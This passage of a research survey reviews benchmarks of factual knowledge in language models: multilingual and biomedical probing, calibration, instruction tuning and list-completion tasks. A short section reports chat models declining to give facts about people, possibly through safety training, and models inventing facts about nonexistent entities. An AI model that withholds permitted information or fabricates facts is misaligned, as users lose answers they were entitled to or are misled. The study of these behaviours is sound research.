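The subject takes the nominative case, which is the dictionary form. The middle bracket has three forms of "was born", for masculine, feminine and neuter subjects. The object takes the case that follows "в" ("in"), which the template labels "Ess". For the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, who was born in Moscow, a script fills it in like this:

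1. It looks up her "sex or gender" statement in Wikidata and picks the feminine verb, родилась.
2. It leaves her name in the nominative.
3. A program called unimorph_inflect changes the city's name from Москва to Москве.
4. The script blanks out Москве, and the model has to produce that form of the name.

Cities, countries and organisations have no such gender statement. For these, the script looks up the entity's type in Wikidata's "instance of" statement and applies the usual grammar for that type. In Greek and French, the ending of a name is often enough to determine its gender. The method still makes some errors, such as always using "в" in the Russian template when a few names, including Florence, need "во".

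The 23 languages in X-FACTR, which come from 11 families, are English, French, Dutch, Spanish, Russian, Greek, Hungarian, Turkish, Hebrew, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Vietnamese, Marathi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tagalog, Cebuano, Waray, Ilokano, Malagasy, Swahili and Yoruba. Native speakers judged the finished sentences in only five of these languages, and they found an average of 88% natural and grammatical. Spanish did best (97.9%), ahead of Yoruba (90.5%) and Greek (86.7%), while Russian (81.9%) and Marathi (82.3%) had the lowest shares.

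Jiang and colleagues attribute most of the errors to awkward wording rather than to the automatic grammar. In their own breakdown, however, most of the faulty sentences in Russian and Marathi had errors of inflection, which affected about 16% of all the Russian sentences and 15% of the Marathi ones.

### Facts recalled in only one language

The multilingual models of 2020 got fewer than 15% of X-FACTR's questions right even in English and Spanish, and fewer than 5% in languages such as Marathi and Yoruba. Of the facts that multilingual BERT got right in at least one language, it got half right in only one and 3% right in more than five. Even English and Dutch, the most similar pair, shared only 34% of their correct answers.

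Some facts are probably easier to recall in the language that mentions them most. The model answered "QQ" when asked in English who develops Tencent QQ, a Chinese messaging program, but correctly named Tencent when asked in Chinese.

However, low scores alone would also produce little overlap. Suppose a model answers 10% of the questions correctly in each of five languages, independently. About 80% of the facts it gets right in at least one language will be right in exactly one. Missing names reduce the overlap further, because X-FACTR has 45,684 facts in English but only 4,053 in Ilokano. The 50% figure is therefore weak evidence that the model stores its facts separately for each language.

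### mLAMA and machine translation

Writing annotated templates takes a skilled speaker of every language. Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021) reduced this work in *Multilingual LAMA* by running LAMA's templates through Google Translate. They checked that each slot had survived and took the names from Wikidata and Google's knowledge graph. Their benchmark, mLAMA, covers 53 languages. On average, 43% of the facts had names in a given language, and they left out languages where 20% or less did.

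The model ranks the objects that occur in the relation instead of guessing freely. For multi-token answers, using this "typed" answer set raised the average score across languages from 3% to 17%.

Multilingual BERT did reasonably well in 21 languages. In the other 32, it scored less than 60% of what it scored in English on the same facts. The language of the question also influenced the answer. For "[X] was created in [Y]", the model's most common answer was Japan in English, Germany in German, Italy in Italian and the Netherlands in Dutch, even though the questions were about the same facts. Taking a majority vote across languages reduced this bias and raised the score from 35.0% in English alone to 41.1%.

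The typed answer sets also make guessing easier, as they did in English. Dufter and colleagues tested nine other languages and found that always giving the most common answer scored between 21% and 24%. Multilingual BERT scored below that baseline in six of them, including Arabic, where it scored 17.2% and the fastText word vectors scored 31.7%. A low mLAMA score can therefore mean that the model recalled almost nothing, even if the score is well above random guessing.

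At first, mLAMA's machine-translated templates seemed good enough. When native speakers corrected the German ones, the score without typed answers rose only from 18.1% to 19.4%. In 14 languages that X-FACTR also covers, multilingual BERT averaged 24% with mLAMA's templates and 23% with X-FACTR's human translations.

### What fluent sentences change

Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, examined the question again with a causal model, Llama 2 7B. They put the names into the English template and then translated the whole sentence, so that the translation program could make the words agree grammatically. They used Google Translate for nine languages. For the four Slavic ones, they also made a second version with GPT-4o-mini, which they instructed to use Wikidata's names. The table gives the percentage of questions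 for which the model ranked a correct answer above all the wrong ones, of which there were up to 50 per question.

| Language | mLAMA template | Google Translate | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 51.2 | 58.6 | 54.5 |
| Czech | 57.9 | 67.0 | 61.5 |
| Ukrainian | 48.8 | 52.5 | 49.2 |
| Croatian | 70.7 | 70.4 | 65.3 |
| Spanish | 72.5 | 72.5 | not tested |
| Chinese | 2.0 | 5.9 | not tested |
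| Vietnamese | 58.7 | 76.5 | not tested |
| Indonesian | 54.7 | 78.6 | not tested |
| Danish | 56.8 | 64.0 | not tested |

Grammar explains only part of these gains. The largest were in Indonesian and Vietnamese, which have little inflection, and Semenov and Sennrich attribute them mostly to better translations of the relation. mLAMA's Czech template also had a translation error: it used "kapitál", which means capital in the financial sense, for a capital city. With the right word, the score for naming a country's capital rose from 52% to 89%.

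Google Translate also sometimes added helpful words, such as "film" before a film's title, which give the model information that the template lacks. GPT-4o-mini had less freedom, and its sentences changed the four Slavic scores by +3.3, +3.6, +0.4 and −5.4 points, an average gain of about half a point. The case for fixing mistranslations is therefore much stronger than for fixing endings, at least for this one model.

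The study shows how risky it is to compare languages. The same model scores about 18 points higher in Spanish than in Indonesian with mLAMA's templates, but six points higher in Indonesian with whole-sentence translations. Neither gap measures a difference in knowledge, because the two languages also have different sets of facts. A fair comparison needs the same facts in each language and templates that a fluent speaker has read with real names filled in. If the script inflects the correct answer, it should also inflect the wrong options, or the ending will reveal the correct one.

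Word order is also a problem. In Turkish, Hindi and Japanese, the verb normally comes last, so a causal model reaches the blank before the verb that expresses the relation. Ranking complete sentences avoids this.

### Learned in Persian or carried over from English?

Even with perfect sentences, a right answer in Persian doesn't show whether the model learned the fact from Persian or English text. To separate the two, Oji and colleagues controlled the training data. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on different versions of a large Persian collection. They then tested it on their 500 facts, with four closely related wrong options per question, using Persian templates written by a native speaker.

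| Persian training text | Right answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| No sentences with both subject and object | 40.0% |
| No sentences with the subject | 32.4% |
| Random sentences removed, but none with a test subject or object | 47.2% |

The first row is a better baseline than the 20% expected from random guessing, because this model had never been trained on Persian. The complete text added 20.6 points. Removing every sentence about the subjects cut that gain by 14.2 points, which the model had presumably learned directly in Persian. The remaining 6.4 points are the best evidence of transfer from English. Removing a similar amount of other text did not lower the score (last row), so the drop came from losing those particular sentences.

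There was some transfer, but not much, given that the model got about half of the same facts right in English. The estimate is also imprecise, because each score has a margin of error of about four points.

The test may be harder than real conditions, because removing every sentence about Einstein also removes his name in Persian script. The model then has to connect a spelling it has never seen with the Latin one it knows. Oji and colleagues put the names back in neutral sentences, but the score fell to 28.0%, possibly because the sentences were repetitive. Transfer might be easier between languages that share a script, or in a larger model.

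How often a subject appears in English text mattered too. Of the facts the model got right in English, it also got 41.5% right in Persian for internationally known subjects, but 25.0% for subjects from the Persian-speaking world, who appear far less often in English text. The 25.0% figure is based on only about 24 facts.

### From capitals to drugs and genes

*Can Language Models be Biomedical Knowledge Bases?* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) applies the method to medicine, with questions that are still in English but use medical names. Its benchmark, BioLAMA, is built from about 49,000 triples in 36 relations. Some came from Wikidata through SPARQL queries. The rest came from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database (CTD), which records how chemicals affect genes and diseases, and from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which combines many medical vocabularies.

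They adapted LAMA's method in several ways:

- **Names.** Answers average 4.5 tokens, so the single-token rule would have removed most of the test. The limit is ten tokens, which covers 90% of the names. Facts whose subject contains the answer, such as "iron deficiency" and "iron", are out.
- **Templates.** Domain experts wrote several per relation, and the researchers kept the one that scored best on separate facts. Many end with "such as", as in "[X] has symptoms such as [Y]", which suits questions with several right answers.
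- **Scoring.** The model fills up to ten blanks without a list of options. It gets credit if any listed answer is its first guess, or among its first five.

Templates chosen by score do not always match the relation they are meant to test. For the UMLS relation "may treat", the chosen template is "The most widely used drug for preventing [X] is [Y]", which is about prevention instead of treatment.

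The best model was Bio-LM, a masked model trained on biomedical papers. These are its first-guess scores, in percent, alongside those of two simpler methods. The trained prompts come from OptiPrompt.

| Source | Most common answer every time | Search tool | Bio-LM, expert templates | Bio-LM, trained prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTD | 11.1 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 |
| UMLS | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 8.3 |
| Wikidata | 5.8 | 7.0 | 12.0 | 10.6 |

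With trained prompts, Bio-LM's top prediction was correct 7.3% of the time on average, and its top five included a correct answer 18.5% of the time. With the expert templates, ordinary BERT's top prediction was correct 0.9% of the time. On CTD and UMLS, even Bio-LM did worse than always giving the same answer. Its predictions were also repetitive. For the symptoms of various rare tumours, it kept predicting "pain", "headache" and "swelling", which are sometimes correct.

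A second test from UMLS, in *Rewire-then-Probe* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2021), had similar problems. Only 2.6% of its answers were single tokens, and existing methods got less than 1% right on the first guess. The researchers filtered out UMLS names that hardly resemble language, such as "t(8;21)(q22;q22)" for a rearrangement of chromosomes. Their own method briefly retrains the model to match the two halves of a sentence and then ranks the known names. It got 5.7% right, so part of the failure lay in how the earlier methods extracted answers.

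Newer models score much higher on questions with fewer possible answers, but such questions are also easier to answer correctly without knowledge. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned UMLS triples into statements that a model must call true or false. The GPT models they tested averaged 83% and the Claude 3 models 77%. But each true statement came with three false ones, so a program that always answers "false" would score 75%.

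*LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) reports the most informative of the later tests, which compares models' accuracy on which diseases a drug treats and which conditions rule it out. It used 1,800 facts from PrimeKG, a medical knowledge base, and had models complete sentences like "X is a drug used to treat the disease called" with one of five options. Accuracy on what a drug treats rose from 31.5% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 49.8% for the largest tested (14 billion). Accuracy on which conditions rule a drug out stayed between 22% and 27% at every size, while guessing would score 20%.

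One likely reason is that the training text seldom mentions these dangers. Wikipedia's articles on 574 drugs named 20% of the sampled uses but only 10% of the conditions that rule a drug out. That can't be the whole explanation, because even on facts that Wikipedia does name, the largest model got 84% of the uses right and 40% of the dangers. Rayeed and colleagues suggest that articles state a drug's uses prominently and put the warnings in long lists. When they gave three other models of 7 to 8 billion parameters a passage naming the right condition, accuracy rose by 14 points for dangers and 11 for uses. The models could therefore use written warnings roughly as well as written benefits.

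## What do these benchmarks show about current models?

The largest model in Rayeed and colleagues' test of drug facts has 14 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Most people now ask factual questions of chat models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which run on the companies' servers. The scoring methods that worked for BERT often don't work on these models, so much of the evidence about them comes from tests that still use triples but don't ask the model to fill in a blank.

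### From blanks to questions

For causal models, builders moved the blank to the end of the sentence or turned the sentence into a question. Developers make chat models by taking a base model, which only continues text, and training it further to follow instructions. This "instruction tuning" prepares the model to answer questions, but it may also change which facts the model produces.

In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) tested this with 100 questions about the areas of lakes and other places. They tried several wordings on each model, sampled 8 to 12 answers per question, and counted the most frequent answer as right if it was within 5% of the true area. The table gives the percentage right with each model's best wording.

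| Model | Base, unfinished sentence | Tuned, chat question | Tuned, unfinished sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88 | 59 | 58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72 | 37 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 64 | 64 |
| Mistral Nemo | 71 | 63 | 66 |

The tuned models did about equally well with both formats, so the tuning mattered much more than the format. For the tuned Gemma 3 27B, the right answer appeared at least once among the samples for only 69% of the questions, against 95% for the base model. Khalil and Mourad conclude that the tuned model lost facts, but this may be too strong. If tuning makes a model's answers less varied, a dozen samples are more likely to miss the right answer, even if the fact is still stored.

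The loss also depends on the model. In a larger test of the complete system, tuning lowered the scores of both Gemma 3 models by 8.5 points and Mistral Nemo's by 1.6, but didn't change Gemma 2 27B's. On questions that ask for lists, however, *ListQA* (2026) found that tuning substantially improved all three models it compared. *ListQA* gave solved examples only to the base models, so part of the difference could come from the prompts. Anyone reporting benchmark results should specify whether the model was base or tuned.

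Commercial models are also difficult to rank. To rank complete sentences, as *BEAR* does, a researcher needs the probability of every token in each supplied sentence. Anyone can compute these for an open model. In 2025, Anthropic's service returned no token probabilities, OpenAI's returned them for some models but not for its reasoning models, and Google's returned them for some versions of Gemini. The returned probabilities covered only the tokens the model had written and a few alternatives to each, which isn't enough to compare 60 finished sentences. Companies change these rules from model to model, so a builder should check the current documentation before choosing a scoring method.

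### Newer scores on BEAR

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* reports accuracy on *BEAR* for 29 open models, averaged over five templates. Here are some of them:

| Model | Type | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Causal, base | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Causal, tuned | 62.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Causal, tuned | 53.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Causal, tuned | 51.0 |
| ModernBERT-large | Masked | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | Masked | 21.1 |
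| BERT-large | Masked | 19.3 |

None of these models beats the 66.9% that Llama 2 13B scored in 2024, and none is close to the strongest models of 2026. The largest has 12 billion parameters. The KAMEL scores with restricted answers include a 70-billion-parameter model, but it dates from 2024.

Newer models don't always score higher. Gemma 3 12B did worse than the older and smaller Gemma 7B. Only the Gemma 3 model had instruction tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of the newer model. Khalil and Mourad found the largest losses from tuning in the Gemma 3 family.

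ModernBERT, a redesigned masked model from late 2024, was trained on hundreds of times as much text as BERT, yet its large version scores less than three points higher than BERT-large. The study includes no diffusion language models, though they would also suit the original format because they generate text by filling in many blanks over several steps.

### Confidence and accuracy

A score of 62% doesn't show which answers are right, so users can tell which ones to trust only if the model's confidence is informative. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right.

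Suppose a model answers 20 questions. Sort them by confidence and split them into two equal groups (invented numbers):

| Group | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most confident answers | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ten least confident answers | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The average gap is 0.20. This is the adaptive calibration error, or ACE, which *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* computes with 20 groups of equal size. With $B$ groups,

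$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} \left| \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \right|$$

where $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of right answers in group $b$ and $\text{conf}_b$ is the average confidence. The study treats anything below 0.1 as well calibrated.

A model's confidence can be useless even when its ACE is low. A model that is right half the time and always reports a confidence of 0.5 has an ACE of zero, but its confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The study therefore also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The model that always reports 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. The model in the earlier example scores 0.29, which is worse, if every answer has its group's average confidence.

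*BEAR* doesn't ask a model how confident it is, so the study derives confidence in several ways:

- **From one template.** The simplest measure is the top answer's share among the options. In *BEAR*'s Uganda example, Kampala has a share of 65%, so the confidence is 0.65. The margin subtracts the second-best share, 26%, which gives 0.39.
- **From five templates.** The average confidence adds up the chosen answer's share over the templates that produce it, then divides by five. If three templates give Kampala with shares of 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75 and the other two give Nairobi, the result is 0.42. Two other measures use how far the templates agree.
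- **From the wording.** The researchers insert "possibly" or "certainly" into the template, or begin it with "I'm 25% confident that", and check whether the shares change to match.

These are some of the calibration errors:

| Model | Top share | Margin | Average over templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.077 | 0.046 | 0.042 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
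| OPT 125M | 0.299 | 0.153 | 0.116 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.400 | 0.254 | 0.116 |
| BERT-large | 0.452 | 0.302 | 0.198 |

Most models were overconfident by the simplest measure, and masked models were far more overconfident than the rest. BERT-large answered 19% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.45, so its average confidence was about 64% if it was overconfident at every confidence level. Masked models also had worse Brier scores than causal models of similar accuracy.

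The study attributes this to the pseudo-log-likelihood, which ranks sentences but isn't a sentence's log-probability. That seems plausible, because if a masked model strongly associates Uganda with Kampala, the association raises the score both when the model predicts "Kampala" and when it predicts "Uganda". This double counting would exaggerate the gaps between options.

The other two measures in the table do better partly because they tend to produce lower numbers, and lowering an overconfident model's confidence reduces its error even if the new numbers contain no extra information. Discarding doubtful answers gives better evidence that the average is useful. When the researchers dropped Gemma 7B's answers with an average confidence below 0.1, they lost less than 30% of the questions, and accuracy on the rest was about 15 points higher.

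Inserting words had inconsistent effects. "Possibly" reduced the calibration error more reliably than percentages did, but "certainly" also made two tuned Gemma 3 models less overconfident, when it should do the opposite. The insertions also lowered average accuracy, by 1.4 points for "certainly" and by 5.6 points for "I'm 0% confident that".

All of these numbers depend on the list of options. Small causal models looked better calibrated when they had more options, and for larger models the calibration error stabilized only after 15 to 20 options. The researchers don't expect the values to carry over to ordinary use, where models aren't given a list.

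### When a model can decline

*BEAR* always takes the highest-ranked option as the model's answer, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. A chat model can instead respond "I don't know", and models differ greatly in how often they do. A test that allows this response can't score models on wrong answers alone, because a model that declined every question would have none.

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, dropped fixed questions altogether. They gave 20 models the name of an entity and asked for everything the model knew about it, as triples, with an empty list if it didn't know the subject. Another language model then compared the triples with Wikipedia and web pages. Precision is the share of the model's triples that these texts support, and recall is the share of the facts in the texts that the model's triples cover. These are some of the results,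 in percent, for 500 random entities:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 34.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 26.4 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 25.0 | 39.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8 | 8.9 | 16.2 |

The tests ran in September and October 2026, when some of these models already had successors. No model recalled more than 35% of the reference facts, but this may understate the models' knowledge, because the prompt suggests 5 to 10 facts for a little-known subject, while the reference texts yield about 110 per entity on average. Asking for more facts raised GPT-5.4's recall from 20.7% to about 27%, where it levelled off.

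Some facts are also missing because models are cautious about answering. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of the 500 entities when set to reason briefly, but for only 15 when set to reason at length. GPT-5.4 returned nothing for 32 of 100 people, twice as many as in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training makes the model withhold information about people. A forced-choice test would avoid this problem, which gives it some advantage in measuring what a model has stored.

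Three models were also asked about 100 entities that don't exist, such as a Dresden underground railway. GPT-5.4 invented facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. *BEAR* can't detect this, because every question in it has an answer.

### Complete lists from memory

A single blank also can't test whether a model knows all the objects of a relation, or knows that there are none. The LM-KBC challenge tests this by requiring a system to list every correct object for each subject and relation. The correct list can be empty or, for the Turing Award, dozens of names long.

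Kalo, Razniewski and colleagues report in *LM-KBC 2025* that all five teams in the 2025 edition had to use the same model, Qwen3-8B. The organisers barred fine-tuning and outside texts. Razniewski (2025) called this "a true exploration of knowledge within one given LLM". The AKBC Shared Task 2026 kept the same six relations and both bans, but allowed any open models with up to 32 billion parameters in total.

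Each question gets an F1 score, except that when the right answer is empty, an empty list scores 1 and anything else scores 0. According to Khalil and Mourad, nearly 20% of the 2026 questions have no answer, so a program that always returned an empty list would score almost 20% overall. The organisers' baseline, which always answers, scored 30%.

The best system of 2025, by Albert-Roulhac and Zouaq, had the model reason several times and combined the results. The table gives F1 scores, in percent, for this system and two from 2026. Khalil and Mourad's system came third that year, and REAP, by Bui, Do and Nguyen (2026, *REAP*), was not in the top three.

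| Relation | Best of 2025 | REAP | Khalil and Mourad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries with a shared land border | 89 | 95 | 96 |
| Stock exchanges that list a company | 54 | 73 | 87 |
| Area of a place | 32 | 77 | 82 |
| City where a person died | 56 | 53 | 57 |
| Winners of an award | 8 | 37 | 34 |
| Capacity of a venue | 9 | 23 | 32 |
| All questions | 44 | 62 | 68 |

Much of the rise from 2025 to 2026 probably comes from larger models, and the organisers also corrected the answer key. The scores for awards are imprecise because they rest on only ten awards. The scores for cities of death are less impressive than they look, because about 40% of the people in the questions are still alive and a program that never answered would score about 40%.

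REAP uses a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and works in two stages. In the first, the model follows reasoning steps written for each relation. For a country's borders, it checks the east, west, south and north in turn. For awards, it goes through the winners period by period. For a person's city of death, it first determines whether the person is alive, and if so the answer is an empty list. Bui and colleagues call this check an "empty-set gate". The second stage converts the text into a list, mostly with simple rules.

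On a separate set of questions, the full system scored 65%. It scored 57% without the gate, 59% without splitting up the questions, and 43% without the reasoning. Removing the reasoning cut the score for borders from 98% to 27%. The model can't have lost its knowledge of borders, so most of that drop must come from how the system asks for the facts and formats them. Tests of this kind therefore measure a model and its instructions together.

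A model can score well without written reasoning. Khalil and Mourad gave a base model a few solved examples and an unfinished line, sampled 64 to 256 continuations, and kept the objects that recurred often enough. If none did, they returned an empty list. The model sometimes repeatedly named a city of death for someone still living, an error that consistency across samples can't catch, so they added a separate check for whether the person was alive.

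An F1 score doesn't show whether a model left out correct objects or gave wrong ones. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), a test of obscure facts on which sources disagree, separates these errors. It counts a response as complete if it has all the accepted answers and no wrong ones, as partial if it has only some of the accepted answers and no wrong ones, and as failed if it has any wrong answer or no right one.

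### Recall and looking things up

Many chat models can now search the web, so a right answer may come from a page the model has just read. LM-KBC and the AKBC task don't allow this, but an October 2026 study lets models search a copy of Wikidata.

*Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026) used 50 questions that name an entity and ask for one fact about it, and 50 that describe an entity through other, unnamed entities. For example, one of the second kind might ask for a race at a street circuit in a particular season without naming the circuit. The models could search for names, read statements and follow links, either through ordinary tool calls, which put every result into the conversation, or through a program that stored results outside it.

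| Model | Method | Named entity | Described entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Stored results | 46 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Ordinary calls | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-6-luna | Stored results | 42 of 50 | 19 of 50 |
| gpt-6-luna | Ordinary calls | 40 of 50 | 9 of 50 |

Qwen3.8-27B did better when it could store results, so these scores depend heavily on how the search works. With stored results, it reached the right entity for 39 of the 50 described ones but gave only 28 right answers. A wrong answer after reaching the right entity is a failure to use the data and doesn't show that the model lacked a fact.

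Memory may still have helped the models. The software rejected Q-numbers that hadn't appeared in the question or an earlier result, so a model couldn't look up an entity directly by a number it had memorised. But it could recognise a circuit from its description and search for it by name. Chenene and colleagues didn't run the questions with search switched off, which would have shown how many the models could answer from memory.

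*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) comes closer to separating the two, although it doesn't use Wikidata. On 366 questions, some models found the key evidence and others did not. Those that found it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. The models could rarely answer these questions from memory alone, though their memory may have helped them choose better searches.

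### Where triple-based tests remain useful

Ranking still works well for open base models, because their probabilities are available and nobody has trained them to decline to answer. It can also be a quick way to choose a model. Khalil and Mourad's 100 questions about areas took about an hour per model version on one graphics card, and they put the models in the same order as the official test did.

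Researchers also use these tests to track a model's knowledge during training, which *LM-Pub-Quiz* supports, and to trace facts back to the training text, for which *LMEnt* (2025) provides a set of tools.

To study models that read documents, researchers need to measure what the models could answer without them. *CLADE* (2026) does this with drug facts like those in *LABEL*. When a drug's Wikipedia article didn't name the disease, a small Qwen model picked the right disease from five options 25.1% of the time. Chance is 20%, so after correcting for guessing, *CLADE* estimates that the model knew about 6% of these facts, roughly a quarter of what the raw score would suggest.

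Finally, some researchers collect triples from the model instead of testing it on existing ones. They built *GPTKB v1.5*, a knowledge base from 2025, by asking GPT-4.1 about the engineer Vannevar Bush, then about the entities in its answers, and so on. This took 18 days, cost $14,136 in fees, and produced 100 million triples about 6.1 million entities. In a web check of a random sample, 75.5% of the triples were true and 19.5% were false. Only 43% of the entities are in Wikidata, so a benchmark built from Wikidata could not have covered the rest.
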